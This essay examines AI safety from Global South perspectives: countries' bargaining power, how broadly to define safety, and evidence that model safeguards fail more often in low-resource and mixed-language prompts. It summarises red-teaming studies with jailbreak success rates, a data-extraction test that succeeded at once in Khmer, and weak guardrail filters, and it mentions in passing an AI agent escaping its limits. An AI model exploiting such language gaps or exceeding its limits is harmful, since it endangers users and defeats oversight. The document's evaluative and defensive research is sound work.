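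A country can have a great deal at stake but no influence. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that India, Singapore, Brazil and some others have more influence than researchers in this field assume.

The first concerns where companies train their models. In 2023 India's AIRAWAT supercomputer ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres in India over ten years. A host government could make companies report large training runs, fine them if they didn't, and inspect the sites at random. This influence is still mostly potential, since the United States and China host most of the computing power. The paper also notes that governments in the Global South are desperate for investment. A company that disliked India's inspections could look for a country with looser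 ones.

The second claim concerns the workers who compare a model's answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and that model's scores guide further training of the first. Much of the labelling happens in countries such as Kenya and India. Abungu, Malonza and Adan want these countries to raise the minimum wage for this work, require psychological support and tax the contractors, partly because higher costs would make dangerous models harder to build.

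Critics of data extraction also want better pay for data workers, so one policy could serve both agendas. But it would probably do little to slow frontier AI development. Even a large raise for Sama's workers would have been a trivial cost for Meta and would not have stopped it from training anything. Human feedback is also one of the main ways to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so a company that did find it too expensive might make its models less safe rather than slow down. The paper also suggests that rich countries could use aid and loan conditions to persuade governments to tax the industry, which writers who see AI as a new form of colonialism are unlikely to welcome.

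The third claim has held up better over time. When a developer publishes a model for download, other people can fine-tune it, or train it further for their own purposes. One technique cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, so a single processor could handle it. A small team in Bengaluru could then make a powerful, fairly safe model dangerous. The paper proposes risk assessments for such teams, and government approval before release where the risk is severe. It cites tax collection as proof that India and Singapore can run capable agencies when they care enough. But tax offices look for companies with customers and bank accounts, and someone with one processor in a spare room is much harder to find. The argument also applies to every country where people can buy a good processor, so it supports having rules everywhere more than it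 shows that India has special influence.

The last claim, about international negotiations, is the most persuasive. TRIPS, a 1994 trade agreement, required countries to protect patents on medicines for at least 20 years. As HIV spread in South Africa, Brazil and elsewhere, African governments and their allies argued that public health mattered more than patents. In 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license production of patented drugs without the owner's consent. In 2003 they let countries without factories import drugs made under such licenses. The governments that won these decisions had little economic power, but they had a good argument and stayed united.

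Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging precedent. According to the paper, non-aligned countries made the Non-Proliferation Treaty significantly more democratic, but the treaty still divides five nuclear states from everyone else.

Abungu, Malonza and Adan recognise that this influence could make things worse. Governments that came to believe highly capable AI was essential to their development might support weaker international rules and offer companies cheap labour and lax privacy law. Nigeria's attack on "paranoia" in September 2026 is close to what they feared. They recommend including these governments in negotiations from the start, which nearly every critic would support. They also recommend training conferences to inform officials about the risks, though a minister might reasonably ask who decides what is taught.

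The 2023 paper counts Singapore as part of the Global South and cites its data centres, AI talent and research as sources of influence, but the 2024 paper leaves it out. Without Singapore, India has most of the technical influence, and a country like Malawi would rely mainly on its vote and its allies.

### The case for a short list

The view that catastrophic risk concerns the Global South too does not require a narrow definition of AI safety. The 2024 paper's list covers subjects from exports to culture. People in both rich and poor countries make a separate case for keeping the definition narrow.

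This view starts with harms that nobody can undo. A lender that wrongly refuses a loan can reconsider, and a regulator can learn from the mistake and change the rules. But an engineered virus can't be recalled once someone releases it, and neither can a published model that turns out to help people make one. Society mostly learns to manage technology by trial and error, which fails when the first error is irreversible. So it makes sense to spend heavily on preventing such harms even if they are unlikely.

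How much weight a catastrophic risk deserves depends on how likely it is. Suppose an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, the average toll is 10,000 deaths a year. If it is 1 in 100,000, the average is 100. A fault in clinical software that killed 2,000 people every year would rank below the pandemic in the first case and above it in the second. Nobody can measure the chance of something that has never happened, so the ranking depends on a guess, and it matters a great deal who makes it.

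Defenders of a short list of safety harms can add that other bodies are already responsible for the rest. Financial regulators deal with lenders, labour courts with employers, and data protection offices with misuse of personal records. Before safety institutes existed, hardly anyone in government was responsible for finding out whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. An institute that also had to oversee lenders would duplicate the financial regulators' work and have less time for weapons testing, which nobody else does.

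Another problem is that a term broad enough to cover every harm doesn't help anyone set priorities. Even documents about frontier AI tend to cover a wide range of risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts frontier risks into five areas: crime, information, critical systems, society and catastrophe. An institute with 20 evaluators that gave each area equal attention would have four people working on catastrophe. If it added working conditions, water and market power, it would have perhaps two. If the list kept growing, the institute would eventually have too few people on each area to tell a minister anything useful about any of them.

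### What the critics answer

The weakest part of this case in poor countries is the claim that other agencies will deal with other harms. When a British official says that discrimination in lending is another agency's job, that agency usually exists. But by the African white paper's count, a third of the continent's countries had no data protection law, let alone an office with staff to enforce it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* finds gaps beyond Africa too, with fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed having fairly stable arrangements for limiting risks at deployment, for governing data or for reporting incidents.

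But this reply proves less than critics sometimes suggest. A country that cannot staff a data protection office cannot staff a safety institute either. For most governments that have neither, the data protection office is the better one to build first, because it can act on harms at home, whereas a new safety institute in Lilongwe would be unlikely to get access to unreleased models.

The 2024 paper partly concedes the point. It says Global South governments are poorly equipped to police AI within their borders, and that there was no known case of their regulators investigating the use of AI. It therefore argues for influencing developers early. A critic could respond that the regulators should be strengthened instead, and there has been some progress. By March 2026, Kenya's data protection regulator was investigating Meta's AI glasses.

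Critics also reply that the people who rank the risks are a small group with similar backgrounds. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that institutions in the Global North define safety in terms of existential risk and keeping up with frontier AI, while people in the Global South already face over-policing, biometric systems that exclude them and imported tools used to suppress dissent. This objection is strong where the ranking depends on a guess about probability. A group drawn mostly from European and North American institutions, like the writers of the International AI Safety Report, may well underrate the danger of being denied food aid because of a fingerprint scan.

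The same paper objects to rules that apply above a fixed amount of computing power, which it says keep out local developers and leave poorer countries dependent on foreign services. That seems mistaken if the threshold is high, because the rules would then apply to a handful of very large companies and not to a start-up in Accra. The objection is stronger against export controls on chips, which can affect everyone.

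The critics' point about small circles also applies to Abungu's side. Abungu helped write the 2023 and 2024 papers, the study of African evaluations, and the proposal by Wiaterek and colleagues for an African task force, so these four works are not independent perspectives from the Global South. They do more than relay a Northern argument, though, since they change it considerably, most of all by measuring catastrophe against a poor country's economy.

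The critics have a partial answer to the argument about irreversibility. Iluobe and Selvan point out that infrastructure and governance arrangements are hard to reverse once a country has settled into them. A government that builds its welfare system around one foreign supplier may be stuck with that supplier for 20 years. This is a serious harm, but it differs from extinction because the next government can at least try to undo it.

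### Where the two agendas compete

Abungu also co-wrote the African white paper, which adopts a very broad view of safety, so one person can evidently work on both agendas. The 2023 paper ends by calling catastrophe "one of several important concerns", and Orembo, on the other side, accepts that frontier dangers are a legitimate concern. It is harder to say what happens when a ministry has to choose between the two agendas.

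Some work reduces both catastrophic risks and present-day harms. A health ministry that detects outbreaks sooner can better protect people from both engineered diseases and cholera. A public register of AI incidents could record both a wrongly refused welfare claim and an AI agent that escaped its limits. Inspect, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets researchers write their own tests, so a team could use it to check both whether a model helps with weapons and whether it gives safe advice in Hausa.

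Staff are the scarcest resource. Ireri and colleagues recommend that foreign specialists estimate what a model can do, while African health officials, biosecurity experts and conflict analysts estimate what would follow if someone misused it locally. This division of labour is sensible, but it would take the African specialists away from their existing work. An epidemiologist who spends a week estimating the likely toll of an AI-designed virus has a week less to work on the diseases that are killing people now. Software engineers face a similar choice between testing frontier models and checking the systems their own government has bought.

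Competition for money is harder to judge. Ireri and colleagues report that second-hand hardware capable of running large frontier models costs between $40,000 and $300,000 or more. At a hypothetical salary of $15,000 a year, $300,000 would pay ten people to hear welfare appeals for two years. If the money comes from the national budget, the appeals are probably the better use of it. But much of the funding comes from abroad, and if an African laboratory turns down money from a foundation that supports work on catastrophic risk, the foundation might give it to a laboratory in Oxford rather than pay for appeals officers.

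Another reason for poor countries to spend cautiously is that preventing a global catastrophe benefits everyone, whoever pays. If British evaluators prevented a pandemic, Kenya would be just as safe as if it had paid for the work itself. Rich countries and the companies can afford the tests, and the companies create the danger. Poor countries' large stake in prevention is therefore a better reason to demand that others pay than to pay themselves.

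Diplomacy costs less than hardware but needs the same few specialists. Wiaterek and colleagues describe engagement with international bodies as low in cost and high in reward. That may not hold for a ministry with two AI specialists, who may both be needed at home and can attend only one negotiation at a time. If they spend the session on verifying frontier tests, others will settle labour standards or access to computing power without them.

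Countries could reduce this conflict by negotiating over both at once. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes rapid joint responses to AI emergencies, such as halting a model's deployment, and the transfer of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries. It models the emergency responses on the World Health Organization's emergency committee and the transfers on the technology provisions of TRIPS. TRIPS is an unfortunate model, because poor countries had to fight for years to get affordable medicines under it. But the bargain itself is sound, since developing countries would have a reason to support controls on frontier AI and rich countries would have to offer something in return. Governments that accept the controls before they receive the computing power, however, will have given up most of their bargaining power.

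## Whether safeguards work in languages other than English

Critics say that safeguards that work in English often fail in other languages. This is their most testable claim, since anyone with a model, prompts and fluent speakers can check it. It would matter to a government that accepted foreign controls on frontier AI in exchange for computing power, because that government would be relying on other people's safety tests, many of which are in English. Some officials who run the tests agree with the critics. An official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that guardrails that look robust in English can quietly fail when users switch to another language or to local slang.

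Safeguards can fail in three ways, and a single "safety score" may mix them together:

- A model answers a harmful request that it would have refused in English.
- A model, or a filter attached to it, blocks harmless speech.
- A model gives an ordinary user false or dangerous advice.

Making a model refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. A model that refused every message in Hausa would never help a criminal who wrote in Hausa, but it would also refuse to help a Hausa speaker who asked how to treat malaria.

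### Why safety training may not carry over

Language models learn first from large amounts of text and then from examples of how to behave. Both stages favour English. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests mostly with examples in English and a few other major languages, and they hope it will also refuse them in other languages. A low-resource language, such as Hausa, has little machine-readable text for training and testing AI, however many people speak it.

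The way models process text adds to the problem. Software first splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, favouring those that were common in the text its designers used. A common English word is usually a single token, but a word in Amharic or Telugu may break into many fragments that mean little separately, and the model has trained on far fewer examples of how they fit together. People writing in these languages also pay more for the same sentence, because companies usually charge by the token.

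Human raters are scarce, so developers and researchers often use a second model to judge the first one's answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with human annotators in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the automated judge accepted it because of the warning.

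Developers can correct a factual error in a trained model without retraining it. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) report in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* that corrections made in English often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A company could therefore correct a dangerous claim about a drug, check the correction in English, and leave the old claim in place for Tamil speakers.

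Models that fail to refuse harmful requests in other languages may still recognise the harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examines the internal activity of open models and finds that it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in lower-resource languages. The signal is weaker, and the models often don't refuse even when it is present. If this holds generally, developers may not have to train each model to recognise harm in every language. They could instead strengthen the link between the existing signal and refusal, which would presumably cost less.

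### Harmful requests that models answer

Banerjee and colleagues, who work in India and the Netherlands, bring together four of their own group's studies.

| What they studied | Languages or cultures | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 3,150 translated prompts across 10 languages | Far more unsafe answers in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts |
| Messages that mix languages | Mixtures such as Hindi–English and Arabic–English | Harmful requests succeeded about 69% of the time, against 9% in English alone |
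| Cultural harm | 11 cultures and 11 areas of social life | Answers that passed toxicity tests still struck local people as insensitive or harmful |
| Corrections to facts | 5 high-resource and 3 low-resource languages | Corrections made in English often did not carry over |

The low-resource languages in the first study were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and the models were open ones from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. A low-resource language can still have many speakers, as Bengali does, with well over 200 million.

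The result for mixed languages matters most in practice because hundreds of millions of people mix English into Hindi or Arabic in ordinary messages. In some Hindi and Arabic cases, the rate exceeded 90%. Many of the prompts were paraphrases researchers constructed for the test, but the same weakness appeared in real users' messages. A developer who tested a model only in pure English and pure Hindi would miss this weakness.

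The four studies are all from one group in 2025, and Banerjee and colleagues do not report results for the leading closed models. Their evidence shows that many downloadable models had a serious problem, but it supports fewer conclusions about the chatbots most people use.

Governments have run a broader test through the international network of safety institutes. Members translated a set of English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass a model's rules. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and human annotators judged whether the answers were acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model had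 which rate.

Results in other languages were generally within about 10 to 15% of the English result, a much smaller gap than for mixed languages. The gap also appeared in rich countries' languages. In the hardest category, attempts to talk a model out of its rules, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese and Korean as well as Swahili. Results on privacy were worse in English than in several other languages. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category, so a Kenyan company's choice of model could matter more than the language its customers speak.

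These results appeared as a paper in January 2026, but Singapore's minister for digital development had already presented the joint report at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Resaro's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*. Both models date from 2024. The institutes ran most of the tests only once and call the findings indicative.

The most informative recent test is *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which has about 2,000 prompts for each of ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Every scenario comes with two harmful requests and two harmless ones, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. An automated judge rated ten models' answers on how well they handled safety and on language quality. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models.

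| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 |

The gap between English and the African languages is about 2 points for the best model and 44 for the worst. Models that write poorly in the African languages also handle safety poorly in them.

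A model's poor command of a language can also make it look safer than it is. Azime and colleagues found many cases in which a model failed to help with a harmful request only because its answer was broken or irrelevant. A test that recorded only whether the user got help would count those answers as safe. If developers later improved the model's Wolof without improving its safeguards, the same requests might start to work. Some of the improvements that speakers of these languages want could therefore make models more dangerous for a time.

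The scores warrant caution. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to the same family as the top-scoring model, although people checked a sample of its judgements. The scenarios describe local situations, but another model, Grok 3, wrote them and the prompts in English. Software then translated them into the African languages, and native speakers corrected the translations.

Applications built on top of models show a similar pattern. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make simulated applications reveal protected data. The applications tended to reveal it sooner in languages they had not been tuned for. One participant needed more than an hour to get the data from an application in English but got it from the same application immediately in Khmer. That is a single case, and Singapore had published only its first observations.

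### Harmless speech that systems block

Companies often place a filter, or guardrail model, between the user and the chatbot to label each message safe or unsafe. Azime and colleagues found that nearly half of the guardrail models they tested scored 53.1 or lower on African-language prompts, on a measure where random guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used families of filter, mostly missed harmful messages. Most of the others tended to flag harmless ones.

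A company that installs one of these filters for Yoruba speakers is therefore choosing, perhaps unknowingly, between letting abuse through and wrongly blocking what its customers say. People in the Middle East and North Africa faced the second problem in 2020, when Meta's moderation system wrongly flagged many of their posts.

Results for medical questions are more encouraging. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 medical questions in each of nine languages to four commercial models and counted the answers that explicitly declined to help and contained nothing useful. GPT-4o gave 16 such answers out of 3,600 (0.44%), 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 gave about two, and Gemini 3 Flash gave none.

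The old pattern of refusals was unfair to Swahili and Zulu speakers, but even at its worst it affected one question in 50. On this evidence, commercial models rarely refuse to answer patients because of their language. However, the count excludes vague or wrong answers, which may well do more harm than refusals.

### False and dangerous advice

The United Nations panel's Tigrinya example, in which antibiotics became insecticides, is a mistake of this kind. The sentence was harmless, so no safeguard failed by letting it through, and training a model to refuse more requests would not have helped.

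In the study behind the example, Nigatu and colleagues found that such errors were most common with medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms, figurative language and differences in word order. Steps taken before translation did not reduce the clinical risk when the translation model was poor.

Larger models give more correct answers. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) rated the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. The standard version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 4.48 in English and averaged 2.67 in low-resource languages. The version with 70 billion parameters scored 4.80 and 4.01. The gap shrank from 1.81 points to 0.79, in line with the Nigerian comparison of small and frontier models in Hausa. But a rural clinic with an ordinary laptop and an unreliable connection can run only the smaller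 model.

As models become more fluent in a language, their remaining errors may also become harder to notice. The United Nations panel points out that models produce fluent text more easily than factual text, and that people often take confidence as a sign of reliability. A patient who would dismiss a garbled reply could mistake a wrong dose in fluent Hausa for sound advice.

The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless they have been adapted, constrained and tested for the local language and culture. As an example of the benefits of adaptation, it cites an assistant in one country's national health app that was 93% accurate at triaging patients, while a comparable foreign product was 85% accurate.

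Most safeguard tests include nothing like this. The five categories in the institutes' joint test did not cover a wrong dose or a mistranslated diagnosis. Critics who say that the safety agenda overlooks ordinary users have a stronger case on errors like these than on refusals.

### Whose law and history a test assumes

A translated test still reflects the society it was written for. Canadian officials found this when they judged the Cantonese answers in the joint test by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. In Canada that copyright expired at the start of 2016, 50 years after Eliot's death, so helping with the request would not have contributed to any infringement there.

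The poem was published in 1922 and is out of copyright in the United States too, so this is not a case of American law being imposed on everyone else. It remains protected in Britain until the end of 2035. Some of the imported assumptions were not Western either. Some prompts came from a Japanese collection, so a model answering in Telugu was asked about the family of a man in Yokohama. Its reply was incomprehensible, and it is hard to know how much the odd question contributed.

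Politeness norms affect the scoring as well. The annotators reported that models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided a flat refusal because it would seem rude. In Cantonese, models sometimes steered the user towards something legal without saying no. An evaluator who counted only explicit refusals like "I can't help with that" would rate these models as less safe than they were.

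History matters most for detecting hate speech. Before and during the 1994 genocide, extremists in Rwanda called Tutsi people *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. A list of slurs compiled from American history would not contain the word, but a filter that blocked it regardless of context would also block Rwandans from writing about the insect.

Singapore has tried to build tests from local knowledge. For IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), experts from nine Asian countries first identified the biases that mattered most in their own countries. India's group added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, neither of which fitted the organisers' standard categories. Then 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology questioned four models, acting as ordinary users without malicious intent. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of their examples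 as biased, and 86.1% of those took only one message to produce. The models readily produced flattering stereotypes, for instance when a tester asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted examples of biased answers, and English for 30.6%. These are shares of the successful attempts, so they can't show whether safeguards are weaker outside English without the number of attempts in each language. If the same share of attempts was in regional languages, the models did equally well in English and regional languages. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the result. The exercise better supports the claim that biased answers are easy to get in everyday use than the claim that models are safer in English.

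Local knowledge can improve a safety test, but local law is not always a good guide to what a model should do. Thai law punishes insults to the monarchy with up to 15 years in prison. A benchmark that followed this law would penalize a model for helping a student write an essay criticizing the king. Someone has to decide which local rules a safety test should adopt, and a government may be the wrong body to make that decision.

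### Are newer models closing the gap?

Developers can reply that these failures occur in old or weak models and will disappear as the technology improves. Refusal results from the best current models support this reply. GPT-5.6 Luna lost only about 2 points between English and the ten African languages, and *HealMed* found almost no wrongful refusals in recent commercial models.

The United Nations panel is more pessimistic, stating that gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages persist and are not narrowing. For this it cites two surveys of research on bias and a list of research questions, none of which directly tests whether successive models refuse harmful requests more consistently. For its claim that models produce unsafe answers more readily in low-resource languages, it cites papers from 2024 and 2025. The panel was probably right about the models in those papers, but its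 evidence doesn't establish whether that has changed since.

Recent models can still be much less safe in the African languages than in English. Qwen3.5 4B, a small model from 2026, scored 78.0 for safety in English and 36.0 in the African languages. That 42-point gap is almost as wide as the one for Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024. Size and the developer's effort appear to matter more than the release date. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent commercial model, was about 15% worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in the African languages than in English.

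So the reply is fairly convincing for someone in Lagos who uses a leading chatbot, but it fails for someone whose bank or clinic has installed a small model because the model is free, cheap to run or able to work offline.

### An engineering problem within the existing agenda?

A second reply is that weak safeguards in Swahili are an ordinary technical fault, which engineers can fix without redefining AI safety. Much of the research supports this view. Banerjee and colleagues describe one repair that adjusts about 3% of a model's parameters and improved safety in all ten languages tested. Another repair recovered about 80% of the safety lost when users mixed languages. Azime and colleagues trained a small filter that performs competitively with models up to 30 times its size. Further training on their examples raised the score of another small model, Tiny Aya Earth, from 75.5 to 86.8 at telling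 harmful prompts from harmless ones in the African languages, although similar training made a different model worse at naming the type of harm.

Safety institutes ran the joint test, and companies at the New Delhi summit promised more evaluation in different languages. The frontier agenda can therefore accommodate this problem, contrary to what some critics say, though they can still argue that it gets too little attention. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which measures how refusals differ between English and Somali in open models, cites a 2025 survey that found safety research still strongly centred on English.

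Cost is a poor reason not to test safeguards in more languages. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI. *AfriGuard* credits three annotators and translators for each of its ten languages. At that rate, 1,000 languages would need 3,000 people, who would cost $15 million at an assumed $5,000 each. By the panel's figures, leading AI companies' annualized revenue exceeded $70 billion in 2026. Coordinators, computing time and repeat tests would add to the bill, and some languages would need far more work than others, but the total would still be small for the industry.

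Engineers can make a model refuse in Amharic whatever it refuses in English, but they cannot work out from the English data which Amharic phrases incite violence, or whether a model should follow Thai law on the monarchy. *AfriGuard* provides some evidence that this matters. Its ten categories of harm draw partly on work by Samuel Segun, a co-author of the paper and lead author of the African white paper on safety. Models repeatedly did worst on the categories for systemic and ethical risk. Developers may not have thought about those harms, but the poor results may also reflect overlap between the categories, since annotators had to choose one label for prompts that often fitted several.

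### The measurement that would settle it

A developer could truthfully report that the safety gap between languages is shrinking, while a critic could use the same figures to show that it is growing. Suppose a model's rate of dangerous answers falls from 10% to 1% in English and from 40% to 8% in Hausa. The difference between the two rates has shrunk by about three-quarters, from 30 percentage points to 7, but the Hausa rate has risen from 4 times the English rate to 8 times.

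The real figures can also be read two ways. GPT-5.6 Luna fell 1.2 points short of a perfect safety score in English and 3.3 points short in the African languages. The difference is only 2.1 points, but the shortfall in the African languages is nearly three times as large. The absolute rate in its own language matters most to a clinic deciding whether to use a model, while the ratio is more useful for judging whether developers treat their users equally.

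The dispute depends mainly on how often the models people actually use give dangerous advice in each language, and how that rate changes between releases. To measure this, evaluators would need questions written by local speakers and kept private so that developers could not train on them, as well as native speakers to mark the answers. They would also have to report harmful help and wrongful blocking separately, so that readers could see whether a model had improved on one by getting worse on the other.

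If the rate of dangerous advice in Hausa and Tigrinya fell towards the English rate within a release or two, including in small offline models, the problem would be an engineering one that existing safety research was already solving. The critics would be right that this research had been measuring the wrong thing if refusals improved everywhere but the advice stayed bad. The institutes could begin by repeating their joint test on current large and small models, with medical advice as a sixth category.

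## Whether regions rank AI harms differently and bear them unequally

Critics say the institutes' tests reflect British and American priorities, and adding medical advice to the tests would change those priorities. Critics often add that AI does more harm in poorer countries, which is a separate factual claim. People in Lagos and Chicago could worry about the same harms in the same order even if people in Lagos lost far more money to scams. They could also rank the harms quite differently and suffer about equally.

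### What newspapers report

Regional priorities can be compared in one way by counting what newspapers write about. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that described harmful effects, summarise each effect and assign it to a category.

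The largest category, "societal risks", covers job losses, deception, election misinformation, authoritarian uses of AI and damage to journalism. It came first in every region.

| Region | Share of these articles reporting societal risks | Country that supplied most of the region's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 55.6% | Nigeria (55%) |
| Europe | 52.2% | United Kingdom (68%) |
| North America | 50.9% | United States (91%) |
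| Oceania | 50.2% | Australia (65%) |
| Asia | 48.6% | India (48%) |
| Middle East | 43.0% | Israel (92%) |

Existential risks, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, appeared in only 7.2% of the articles. African papers covered them least, as critics would expect, but North American papers were also below the average, at 6.7%. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share, at 9.0% each. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%, a gap as large as the one between Europe and North America.

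Africa's 4.7-point lead over North America on societal risks is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on a small sample. African newspapers supplied only 1,693 of the 42,853 articles in the full collection. If they described harm as often as the others, the 55.6% figure is based on about 640 articles. A sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points.

The regional labels are also misleading. The study covers only free English-language articles, so its "Middle East" is almost entirely Israel, and British and Irish papers supplied 87% of its European articles. Latin America is missing. A Nigerian newspaper in English may also report different concerns from a radio station that broadcasts in Hausa.

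To check GPT-4o, Allaham and colleagues labelled 1,060 of the summaries by hand. Its F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses cases or puts them in the wrong category, averaged 0.60 out of 1 across the categories. They therefore reported regional results only for the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases. It did relatively well on existential risk, finding 95% of the cases, but a quarter of the summaries it labelled existential belonged elsewhere. The instructions printed in the paper define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently by mistake. If GPT-4o received the same text, it may have counted some complaints about access as fears of extinction.

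The excluded categories matter more for this dispute because critics would most expect African and American papers to differ on them. GPT-4o found only 27% of the cases about concentrated power and 57% of those about unfairness and unequal access, so both categories were left out.

The categories also do not match the frontier safety agenda. Cyberattacks fall under legal and rights-related risks, and help with weapons falls under content safety, along with hate speech and pornography. The low figure for existential risk therefore understates how much newspapers write about frontier dangers.

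### What experts rank

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage of similar scale to something like democracy or privacy.

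Assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, races between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed that governments and companies adopted practical, cost-effective safeguards.

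| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with safeguards | Panel members claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 84 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 34 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 66 |
| Concentration of power | 11% | 80 |

About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. With safeguards in place, the panel rated environmental harm and inequality about as likely to cause a catastrophe as weapons, so the claim that Western experts ignore such harms does not hold for this panel.

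However, the experts gave these estimates only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so the environmental figure comes from at most 34 people. People who study a danger may well be more worried about it than their colleagues, though that applies to the weapons specialists too. The small groups also make the ranking imprecise. For weapons and cyberattacks without new safeguards, the 95% confidence interval ran from 15.1% to 27.5%, so a one-percentage-point difference between two risks means very little.

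Everyone on the panel could choose three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power, chosen by 23.5%. People who do not study AI therefore also worried about who controls it.

Like the dollar thresholds that Ireri and colleagues wanted to replace, the $100 billion figure is not adjusted for the size of the economy that suffers the loss. A fairly small worldwide loss of wages could therefore count as a catastrophe on this scale, while a financial crisis that ruined Kenya might not.

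The study cannot show whether regions disagree, because its regional breakdown of 211 experts includes only two from Africa and three from Latin America. Another survey, *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), is similarly unbalanced, with 91% of its 54 experts based in Europe or North America. Asking 100 experts from Africa and 100 from Latin America about the same 24 risks would be a cheap way to find out, and the critics have as much reason as anyone to run that survey.

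For now, critics would do better to argue about budgets than about opinions, because Western experts who take inequality seriously have not persuaded their governments' safety institutes to test for it. The institutes could reply that no laboratory test would detect inequality, which is partly true. But then a risk's place on the agenda depends on how easy it is to test for as well as how bad it is.

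### What the public says

Public surveys often measure how people feel about AI in general. The questionnaire in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, asks whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are and whether it needs regulation. Someone who fears unemployment could give the same answers as someone who fears extinction.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Brazil was closer to the United States than South Korea was, which doesn't fit a divide between rich and poor countries or between the West and everyone else.

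Older surveys give some idea of which harms people fear. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 53% of respondents worldwide expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. In the United States, 34% thought that highly capable AI might be harmful and 12% feared a catastrophe. The questions differ too much for the answers to be ranked, but only a minority feared a catastrophe even in the country that builds most frontier AI.

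*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024), a review of 150 studies published between 2018 and 2023, gives some support to the claim that regions have different worries about AI. Frimpong concludes that Western countries emphasise privacy, surveillance and ethics, while Africa and Asia focus on dependence on foreign technology, state control and jobs. But the review's own summary lists job losses as a concern in both the West and Africa, and privacy as a concern in Kenya and Latin America. The review also covers only English-language studies, and studies about a region may reflect their authors' worries more than its people's.

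Dependence on foreign technology is the most convincing difference Frimpong lists. Many ministers also complained about it at the United Nations in September 2026, and Americans have little reason to worry about it. Allaham and colleagues could not test for it because it belongs with the categories that GPT-4o handled badly.

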